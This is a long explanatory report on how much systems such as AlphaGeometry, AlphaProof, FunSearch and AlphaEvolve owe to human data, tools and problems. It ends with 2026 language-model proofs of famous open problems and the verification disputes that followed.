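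Chervonyi and colleagues describe their language model as based on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose language models, but they mainly took Gemini's network design and training software. A design without its trained parameters contains nothing that Gemini learned from text. The developers could therefore start from random parameters and train on about 300 million synthetic theorems, again made from random diagrams rather than from human problems. They trained some models on formal text alone and others on text with a picture of the diagram.

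They also took a version of Gemini with 3.3 billion parameters, already trained on public mathematics datasets, and trained it further on the synthetic theorems. They compared it with a model of the same size that had started from random parameters. Pretraining on human text led to smaller errors at first, but the difference disappeared after about 200 billion tokens (the units into which text is split). The two models also performed equally well on the 50 olympiad problems.

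The two models nevertheless suggested slightly different points, so the developers used both. In the full system, several models search in parallel and share the facts that the engine proves. The full system's score of 42 therefore includes some help from a model that had learned from human text. That help was probably small, because a version with AlphaGeometry 1's setup solved 38 problems, and the gain of four also reflects other additions, including the new search.

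Chervonyi and colleagues separately used Gemini itself to translate problems into the formal language. The goal of the isosceles triangle problem, for example, becomes `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, meaning that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. They translated several dozen problems by hand and gave Gemini these translations as examples. For each new problem, they asked it for five translations and then for one that combined them. This worked for 33 of the 44 problems that the formal language can express.

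AlphaGeometry 2 sometimes found proofs that people had not. One 2009 problem in the harder set asks for a proof that a triangle is equilateral. Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of computational solutions, but AlphaGeometry 2 constructed about a dozen extra points and proved it using only angles and ratios. The system's limits partly follow from what people left out. Two of the problems it didn't solve involve advanced techniques such as inversion, which turns lines into circles and circles into lines, and the engine has no rules for these techniques.

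### Solvers with no neural network

Later work suggests that much of AlphaGeometry's success came from its symbolic engine. One rival method, published by the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün in 1978, gives every point coordinates, writes the known facts and the goal as polynomial equations, and uses algebra to check whether the goal follows.

The isosceles triangle shows the idea. Put B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*). The fact that AB = AC becomes

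*x*² + *y*² = (*x* − 2)² + *y*², which simplifies to 4*x* − 4 = 0.

The tangents of the angles at B and C are *y*/*x* and *y*/(2 − *x*), so the goal becomes *y*(2 − 2*x*) = 0. The left side equals −(*y*/2)(4*x* − 4), which is zero whenever the known fact holds. This proves the theorem without anyone having to think of the midpoint D. On harder problems the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory, and the resulting proof is hard for a person to follow.

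Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 problems, using an existing program with a limit of 48 hours per problem. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) translated the problems again for a related program and solved 15, although they could not express four of the 30. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each on a laptop. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, together solved 21, compared with an average of 22.9 for silver medallists. Wu's method also solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had missed, bringing their combined total to 27.

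Duan and colleagues still added points but dropped the neural network. Their engine ran about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and solved 25 of the 30 problems with points added at random. Their full system, HAGeo, prefers points that look promising in a numerical drawing of the diagram, such as a place where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It solved 28 using only ordinary processors.

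They then collected 409 olympiad-style problems that are harder on average. The table gives the number solved.

| Method | Solved out of 409 |
|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, with a reduced search | 177 |
| Random points, 2,048 attempts per problem | 204 |
| HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | 263 |
| HAGeo, 8,192 attempts | 287 |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaGeometry, which kept only 16 sequences of suggestions instead of 512 so that it could finish on the same machine. HAGeo's heuristics also encode a human sense of which points are useful. Random points use no such knowledge, but they matched AlphaGeometry on the original 30 problems when a faster engine tested them.

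Open reproductions give a more direct estimate of what the language model adds. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GenesisGeo*, rebuilt AlphaGeometry's method for making data and published the results. Their first version solved 24 of the 30 problems with one model and 26 with two. A later version, trained on a million synthetic problems that took 28 hours to make on 50 processor threads, solved 29. Its engine alone solved 26 when it added points by HAGeo's method. On the larger set, the full system solved 278 problems and the engine alone solved 270. The gains from the network are small, though the search budgets are not directly comparable.

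Zhu and colleagues built their prover on Alibaba's pretrained Qwen language models, so it learned more from human text than AlphaGeometry, which it reproduces. They may not have needed that text, though. Fine-tuning a free model is convenient, and the comparison in AlphaGeometry 2 suggests that pretraining makes little difference in the end.

### Why the recipe is hard to use elsewhere

Trinh and colleagues proposed their approach as a general one and gave four requirements for using it in another branch of mathematics:

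1. a formal implementation of the branch's objects and definitions;
2. a program that generates random starting facts;
3. an engine that deduces their consequences;
4. a traceback procedure for that engine.

The third requirement is unusually easy to meet in plane geometry. A diagram with a fixed number of points allows only finitely many statements about which points are collinear or which lengths and angles are equal, so the engine eventually runs out of new facts. In number theory or algebra, simple rules can produce new expressions indefinitely, and most of them are uninteresting. An engine for such a field needs a way to choose which consequences to pursue, which is close to the problem the learned model was supposed to solve.

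The first requirement can also be difficult to meet. Trinh and colleagues note that formal versions of combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, were at an early stage. Mathlib, the main library of human-written mathematics in Lean, lacked material even on geometry topics such as incircles. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which describes AlphaProof, explains that this made many olympiad geometry questions impractical even to state in Lean. DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 for those questions instead.

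AlphaGeometry's language can't express some geometry problems, too. AlphaGeometry 2 can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. The rest include inequalities, three-dimensional figures and problems with an arbitrary number of points. Systems that write proofs in ordinary language don't need a specialised engine for each subject. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes two such systems, from Google and OpenAI, that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad with full marks on five problems each.

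### Tally for the two versions

The table counts the deduction rules as part of the hand-built engine.

| Kind of human input | What AlphaGeometry received | What changed in AlphaGeometry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and goal | Prove the stated conclusion | More kinds of conclusion, such as finding an angle or describing a moving point |
| Hand-built engines and representations | A deduction engine, a formal language and a catalogue of constructions | A faster engine, a richer language and Gemini's network design |
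| Chosen problems | None in training; 30 translated problems for testing | None in the synthetic data; probably some in the mathematics datasets behind the pretrained model |
| Measurements of nature | None | None |
| Worked solutions | None from people; the engine made 100 million | None from people in the synthetic data; possibly some in the mathematics datasets |
| General text | None | Mathematical text for the pretrained model, and Gemini's own training text for translating problems |
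| Judgement as feedback | None | None in training on the synthetic theorems |

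## What did AlphaProof take from people?

AlphaGeometry's method is hard to use for algebra or number theory, so DeepMind built a different system for those subjects. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof as a system that "trains itself" to prove statements in Lean, using the algorithm behind AlphaZero. AlphaProof discovered most of the proofs it learned from, but it began as a language model trained on human text, then learned to imitate human proofs, and practised almost entirely on problems people had written.

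### Proof as a game

A user states a theorem in Lean, and Lean displays the known facts and the goals still to prove, which together are called the state. The user changes the state by typing commands called tactics. Once no goals remain, a small core program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

For example, one proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" takes four tactics.

| Tactic | Effect | Goals left |
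|---|---|---|
| `intro h` | Adds "P and Q" to the known facts and names it *h* | Q and P |
| `constructor` | Splits the goal in two | Q, P |
| `exact h.2` | Proves Q from the second half of *h* | P |
| `exact h.1` | Proves P from the first half of *h* | None |

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes how DeepMind's researchers made this into a game. The state is the position, a tactic is a move, and each move subtracts one point from the score. If a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts, so the proof above scores −3 although it has four tactics. This favors even splits, so a goal split into two parts of six steps each scores better than one split into parts of two and ten steps, although the total is the same.

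AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It takes the proof state as text, suggests six tactics at a time and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search follows the promising suggestions and runs them in Lean. Because AlphaProof has no opponent, it doesn't have to commit to each move as AlphaZero does. It can keep one search tree for the whole problem and go back to any earlier state.

Human data is more useful for proof than for Go because a prover needs someone or something to supply statements to prove. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and self-play can produce all the other positions from there.

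In Go, even random legal moves eventually produce a winner, so an untrained network gets a result to learn from in every game. AlphaProof learns only from successful attempts, because the developers discard the failures. Its moves are strings of text, and a network with random parameters would write nonsense that Lean would nearly always reject, so it would have very few successes to learn from.

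### Learning to write proofs

DeepMind's researchers first pretrained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, going through the collection roughly 50 times. They describe the result as "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller supply of formal proofs. They removed all Lean code from the collection so that it couldn't contain formal proofs of the test problems, but it may still have included discussions of old olympiad problems in ordinary language.

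The network then trained on about 300,000 examples that the researchers extracted from human proofs in Mathlib. Each example paired a state with the tactic that a human author had used there. The network learned to predict the tactic, much as the first AlphaGo had learned to predict a strong player's next move. It also learned from the lengths of the human proofs to estimate how far a proof was from its end. The tactics came to only about 5 million tokens. This stage took about 10 TPU days (a TPU day is one day's work by one of Google's specialised AI chips).

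Mathlib also supplies the theorems and many of the tactics that AlphaProof uses while it searches. Some tactics are substantial programs, such as `linarith`, which proves inequalities by combining known ones. The researchers added about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics of their own, many of which are now part of Mathlib. Google DeepMind thanked the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible".

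### From a million problems to 80 million

For reinforcement learning, AlphaProof needed a large and varied supply of formal statements. People had written very few of these, but they had published a huge number of problems in ordinary language. The researchers therefore used autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language. They built the translator from Gemini 1.5 Pro in several steps:

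1. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, ranging from pre-algebra to olympiad level. For about 50 of them, they also wrote out the reasoning behind the translation.
2. Gemini wrote similar reasoning for the other translations. After the researchers discarded poor examples, they had about 7,000, because one translation could have several explanations.
3. The translator practised on problems that already had a correct Lean version. AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the correct one, and the successes joined the training examples, which grew to about 70,000.
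4. The translator turned about 1 million human problems into about 80 million formal statements. It produced several translations of each problem, and the researchers ran it again whenever it improved.

Some problems ask for an answer, such as "find all *n* for which…", but a formal theorem has to state the answer. For these problems, the researchers gave the translator plausible answers to include.

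Translating the problems into formal statements took about 100,000 TPU days, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof then spent learning to prove them. People wrote only a few thousand translations, so most of the ability to read mathematical prose came from a general language model.

A panel of about three Lean experts checked the translator on 50 olympiad problems. The translator's first answer was correct for 60% of them, with rates of 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics. The rate for the 80 million training statements could be quite different, because they cover a wider range of difficulty.

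### When the translation is wrong

A wrong translation can still be a good exercise. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a*, and the translator declares *a* and *b* to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the formal statement is false: (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3 rather than 2. If AlphaProof finds this counterexample, it has produced a valid disproof and learned something about natural numbers in Lean.

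This does not show that the original problem was false, though, because Lean has checked only the formal statement, which is a different problem. Conversely, if a translation contains contradictory conditions, anything follows from them, and AlphaProof can "prove" a difficult theorem without doing any of the difficult mathematics. The researchers found statements with contradictory conditions, and others that were false, in miniF2F, a widely used collection of test problems that people had formalized. They corrected the collection before testing AlphaProof on it.

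Translation errors remain common on harder material. *AIProver* (2026) describes an automated system that translates mathematics and proves the translated statements. In one run on 509 hard problems, it produced 378 complete proofs that Lean accepted, but 173 of those proved an unfaithful version of the original statement. *AIProver* warns users about this outcome.

In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), reviewers of a textbook's translation count a faithful statement without a proof as progress, but they undo an unfaithful one even if it has a proof. When the search for a proof stalls, the system looks for a counterexample, because a textbook theorem that is false in translation was probably mistranslated.

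Lean itself could also contain errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of formal statements for testing provers, mentions a flaw in Lean that developers have since fixed. Such flaws seem to be a much smaller problem than unfaithful statements. In the terms of Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument, Lean removes most of the need for people to judge the proof, but someone still has to judge whether the statement expresses the intended claim.

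### Learning by proving and disproving

In the main stage of training, a scheduling program chooses a statement and assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it, with equal probability. The scheduler favours statements that AlphaProof has rarely tried or solves only some of the time. After a failure, it allows a longer search on the next attempt. It stops scheduling statements that AlphaProof has disproved and rarely returns to those that AlphaProof proves every time.

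The network then trained on the steps of its successful proofs and disproofs, which made up 90% of each training batch. Human proof steps from Mathlib made up the other 10% throughout, so AlphaProof never completely stopped imitating people. The problem set also included about 3,500 statements that people had formalized by hand.

AlphaProof eventually proved or disproved most of the statements in its training set. It also solved more problems that it had not trained on, with less searching. By the end, it could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far longer searches.

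### Training on one hard problem

When a long search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof can continue training at test time on variants of it. Gemini writes some of these variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. The researchers guided it with 791 example pairs of problems and variants, and based the kinds of variant on strategies that mathematicians use. Another program makes simpler variations by systematically changing the conditions or the goal. The most promising variants are used to generate more, and the process produces hundreds of thousands of statements for a single problem.

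AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on this set, which includes the original problem. Some variants may be easier to prove, and by proving them the network may learn a step it needs for the original. Wrong or irrelevant variants do little harm, because Lean checks every proof and the variants are only for practice.

The table shows the percentage of 258 past olympiad problems solved at different amounts of computing per problem. Experts had formalized the problems.

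| Computing per problem | All | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2 | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU days | 53.9 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU days | 58.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 |

AlphaProof was weakest in combinatorics, where its translator was also weakest. Poor translations may have given AlphaProof less relevant practice, but combinatorics problems could also be harder to state and solve in Lean. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

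### The 2024 olympiad

The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad was a cleaner test than the past problems because the researchers stopped AlphaProof's main training before the organisers released the questions, so the training text could not have included any discussion of them. AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the geometry problem and AlphaProof attempted the other five.

Lean experts first translated the five problems by hand, and by the end of the first day they had still not managed to translate one of the combinatorics problems. The contest judges had told the researchers that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. The arrangement was reasonable, since human contestants also receive the questions in their own languages, but it means that AlphaProof did not work from the olympiad paper alone. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalized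 three of the five problems, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve. Hand translation may therefore have made little difference to the score, provided that someone could recognise the correct translations.

Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so the researchers had another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generate 500 candidate answers with the help of computer code and some hand-written examples. The correct answer was among the candidates every time. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth, the hardest in the contest.

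A reader raised this issue in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a thread on a forum for Lean users. The second problem asked for all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and the only one is (1, 1). The published proof confirms this answer but doesn't show how anyone found it. Google DeepMind's announcement had credited AlphaProof with "determining the answer", which is true only if "AlphaProof" includes Gemini.

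AlphaProof proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, but neither of the combinatorics problems. Each proof took two to three days of test-time training, while students have nine hours for the whole contest. One of the three was the sixth problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave AlphaProof's proofs full marks. With AlphaGeometry 2's solution, the total was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score.

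In Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), Gowers said he was surprised that AlphaProof sometimes found a clever idea, which he called "a magic key". He wanted more research into how it found such ideas. David Silver of DeepMind acknowledged that the systems were not yet adding to mathematical knowledge.

### How much AlphaProof learned for itself

One of AlphaProof's shorter proofs shows how human and machine contributions combine. A problem from the 2020 olympiad gives four real numbers with *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1, and asks for a proof that

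(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) *a*ᵃ *b*ᵇ *c*ᶜ *d*ᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof starts with a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. It uses the four numbers both as the weights and as the quantities to average, which gives

*a*ᵃ *b*ᵇ *c*ᶜ *d*ᵈ ≤ *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*².

This removes the awkward powers, so it is now enough to prove the polynomial inequality (*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*)(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²) < 1. AlphaProof passes this to `nlinarith`, a Mathlib tactic that tries to prove such inequalities by multiplying and adding known facts. It also gives the tactic hints, including the cubes of *a* − *b*, *b* − *c* and *c* − *d*.

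People wrote the problem, its formal version, the theorem about means and the `nlinarith` program. AlphaProof chose the theorem, decided what to apply it to, and picked the hints. It had not seen a formal solution to this problem, because the researchers kept the test problems out of the formal training data. This is real problem solving, but it depends on a large body of human mathematics.

AlphaProof also writes proofs differently from people. Several of its published proofs use `and` as a variable name and pack many operations into a single line that is very hard to read. Reinforcement learning probably caused this, since the reward favours proofs with few tactics and gives no credit for clarity.

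Like AlphaZero, which inspired it, AlphaProof combines a network, a tree search and training on the program's own successes. But AlphaZero began reinforcement learning with random parameters and, unlike AlphaProof, needed no problems from people. AlphaProof did not learn from scratch, because it had already been trained on human text and on the human demonstrations in Mathlib's proofs before its reinforcement learning began.

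Pretraining made little difference to AlphaGeometry 2's final results, but this is weak evidence that AlphaProof could also have managed without it. AlphaGeometry had an engine that produced 100 million proofs to imitate, while AlphaProof had only Mathlib and whatever it could prove itself. Repeating AlphaProof's training from random parameters would be a good test. *NanoProof* (2026), which describes an open prover, notes that DeepMind released neither AlphaProof's data nor code that others can run, so outside researchers would have to rebuild the system first. The cost would be another obstacle.

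AlphaProof fits Shah's prediction that developers would get general reasoning from human material, at least within mathematics. It can't show whether they had to.

### Open provers

Researchers outside DeepMind have published provers in enough detail to trace their training data, and these provers also start from human text. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a recipe similar to AlphaProof's but without the tree search. They built two translators by training a Qwen language model on problems paired with Lean versions. One learned from an existing collection of pairs, and the other from 170,000 pairs that Anthropic's Claude had produced.

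The translation models turned about 928,000 problems, mostly from school exams, competitions and an online mathematics forum, into 1.64 million formal statements. Lean checked that each statement was valid Lean code. Lean can't check whether a statement matches the original problem, so another Qwen model judged that.

An earlier prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek attempted each statement 16 times. Lin and colleagues kept the proofs that Lean accepted and trained a new prover on them, starting from DeepSeek's base model. The new prover attempted the statements again, and after eight such rounds they had proofs of more than 800,000 statements. Unlike AlphaProof, their prover writes a complete proof without using Lean's state along the way.

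Goedel-Prover solved 57.6% of the problems in miniF2F when allowed 32 attempts at each, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek's prover. On PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university contest, Lin and colleagues first counted eight solutions. They dropped one after learning that its formal statement was a mistranslation, a kind of error that Lean can't detect.

Later open systems have become much stronger. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports that its free model solved 587 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. AlphaProof's best result was 56.1% on its own test subset of 189 problems, so the comparison is rough. *MechGeo* (2026) tests a prover called Numina-Lean-Agent, a set of instructions and tools around a general-purpose DeepSeek model. Such a system needs no prover network of its own, so its knowledge of mathematics comes from what the general model learned. *NanoProof* treats as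 an open question whether small networks with tree search can still compete with large general models given the same computing power.

### AlphaProof's tally

The table separates the network that writes the proofs from the Gemini models that translated problems, wrote variants and guessed answers.

| Kind of human input | What the proof network received | What came through Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and goal | Lean's logic, with a cost of one point per tactic | Translate faithfully, write useful variants and propose answers |
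| Hand-built engines and representations | Lean, Mathlib's theorems and tactics, about 100 added theorems and a tree search | The same formal language |
| Chosen problems | About 3,500 statements that people had formalized, plus the 80 million translations | About 1 million human problems to translate |
| Measurements of nature | None | None |
| Worked solutions | About 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib | About 2,500 expert translations, about 50 of them with written reasoning |
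| General text | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | Gemini's own training text |
| Judgement as feedback | None; Lean checked every proof | Expert ratings for comparing versions of the translator |

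## Why have discovery systems moved to language models trained on human text?

Two DeepMind systems, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), use a ready-made language model to write or edit computer programs, and keep the programs that score best. Unlike AlphaProof, they don't train a network on the problem. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also used general language models to work on conjectures that had been open for decades. This move towards human text has several possible explanations, some with much better evidence than others.

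### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch for problems that are hard to solve but easy to score. The name is short for "searching in the function space", because the system looks for a program that generates a good solution rather than for the solution itself.

Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem. The problem uses points with *n* coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic modulo 3, so that 3 counts as 0. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three add up to zero. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap sets have four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (2,2) breaks the rule because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is zero. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions.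 In eight dimensions there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, far too many to try.

The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch only has to write the function that gives each point its priority, and it does so in a loop:

1. The search starts with a function that gives every point the same priority.
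2. The system picks two earlier functions, favouring short ones with high scores. It labels the worse one `v0` and the better one `v1`, and puts both in a prompt that ends with the heading of an empty function, `v2`.
3. The language model writes `v2`.
4. The system runs the program with the new function. It discards the function if the program runs too long or gives an invalid result. Otherwise it stores the function with its score, the size of the cap set.

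This is an evolutionary algorithm in which the language model mutates programs and the system selects among them by score. To stop the search from settling too early on one idea, the system keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

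A FunSearch run uses about a million samples from a language model whose parameters stay fixed. Only the collection of stored programs improves during the run, whereas AlphaZero's network improved as it played.

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, in only four of 140 runs. It also improved the lower bound on the growth rate of the largest cap sets as the dimension increases, for which the best known upper bound is 2.756. Its first program raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the program treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to solutions with this symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Most of the gain therefore came after people understood what the program was doing.

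FunSearch also produced a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. This search started from a standard human rule called best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, the number of bins best fit used exceeded a theoretical minimum by 3.79%, and the number the new rule used exceeded it by 0.03%.

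Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that their language model makes little use of information about the problem and mainly supplies varied programs that run, "with occasionally interesting ideas". Their results did not depend much on which model they used, provided it had been trained on enough code. Genetic programming, an older method, makes random changes from a list of operations that people have to design for each problem. A language model doesn't need the list because it has learned common patterns from code that people wrote.

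Like AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, FunSearch works best on problems where solutions can be checked quickly and scored finely enough to show small improvements. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable because they saw no way to give a partly finished proof a useful score.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) kept FunSearch's loop but let the language model change much more code. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change files of several hundred lines. It uses two general models from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. It needs thousands of samples instead of millions, so it can spend hours testing a single program.

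The user supplies a starting program, a scoring function and, optionally, background such as equations or research papers. The language model receives earlier programs with their scores and suggests edits, each made up of a block of code to find and a block to replace it. The system tests each new program on easy cases first, and only promising programs go on to the tests that need more computation.

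AlphaTensor looked for matrix multiplication methods by playing a game, while AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for them. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that begins with random numbers and gradually adjusts them until a fixed number of rank-one tensors add up to nearly the right total. In 15 successful changes, it added features such as random noise to help the search explore and a penalty that pushes the numbers towards whole and half numbers. Rounding the numbers then gives a method that a computer can check exactly.

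The table gives some of the results, as numbers of multiplications.

| Matrices | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes. The 4-by-4 result attracted the most attention because nobody in 56 years had improved on applying Strassen's method twice, apart from AlphaTensor's result modulo 2. The new method uses complex numbers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1.

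### What others found about the 48 multiplications

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that the 48-multiplication method had much practical value. He pointed out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so using the method on matrices of real numbers would take between 50 and 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of the 48 are complex. When the method is applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, the work grows as *N*^2.79, compared with about *N*^2.37 for the best methods in theory, which are too cumbersome to use.

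Complex numbers soon turned out to be unnecessary. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only fractions. A change of coordinates doesn't alter the number of multiplications, so the new version also takes 48. This answers Davis's first objection, but not the one about growth. The paper also mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result, which casts some doubt on Novikov and colleagues' claim that AlphaEvolve was the first method to find one.

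*Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that small changes can't shorten one rational version of such a method, because any shorter method would have to replace at least 13 of its 48 products. No two of the 48 products share a factor, so Kauers and Moosbauer's random walk can't make a single flip from that version. The result doesn't rule out a very different method that uses 47 multiplications.

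### Ablations

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested the weakened versions on matrix multiplication. They also tested two of these versions on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in 11, where AlphaEvolve improved the best known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593.

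| What the researchers removed | Matrix multiplication | Kissing number |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution (every attempt starts from the first program) | Worse | Worse |
| Information about the problem in the prompt | Worse | Worse |
| Prompt instructions that the language model suggests | Not as good | Not tested |
| Changes to the whole file (only one function can change) | Worse | Not tested |
| The mix of models (one small model does everything) | Worse | Not tested |

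The last row is the most relevant to the value of human text. AlphaEvolve produced better results with a stronger language model and the same loop, although FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models. One likely reason is that AlphaEvolve leaves more of the work to the model, so the model's quality matters more.

This comparison is limited because the researchers ran each version only three times and tested the small model on only one task. More importantly, both the small model and the stronger ones had learned from human text. The ablation therefore measures the value of a better language model, and a model can be better because it is larger, was trained differently, or has read more.

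*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system of the same kind. Using models whose parameters anyone can download, the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so a good search loop can apparently make up for part of the difference between models.

### General models without a scoring program

AlphaEvolve still needs a person to write a scoring function for each problem, whereas general language models can attempt a problem stated in ordinary words, as the gold-medal systems from Google and OpenAI did at the 2025 olympiad. The Czech business site e15 reports in *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* that ChatGPT earned barely a fifth of the olympiad points in 2023 and that models in 2026 earn full marks in international competitions.

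Olympiad questions have known answers, so they are fairly easy to mark. Open research problems are harder to check. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the first somewhat famous open problem that a language model solved was a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, whose solution OpenAI announced in May 2026.

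In September OpenAI announced a much larger result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions always stay well behaved is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to produce its solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

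OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the proof and the paper don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. AlphaProof's translation errors caused the same kind of mismatch on a smaller scale.

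How much the model found on its own is also disputed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denied this.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Lean checked some of the proofs. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

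Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Reviewers had barely started reading the manuscripts, so three withdrawals don't establish a low error rate. Some papers were also very hard to read. According to a colleague's article in Information Age, one experienced mathematician said that as a journal editor he would have rejected outright a paper on one of his favourite problems.

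OpenAI's next major announcement, on 26 October, included a proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, which is to show that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound. The theory underlies the physics of three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November. They checked that about a million lines of Lean code expressed the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147 pages of prose, which OpenAI had not released.

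Ten days later Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper.

This proof has had the most thorough independent checking. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that all 175,187 files were valid, that the statement was the original hypothesis, and that the proof made no extra assumptions. They used several proof checkers written in different ways. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Institute will not consider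 a prize until the proof has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

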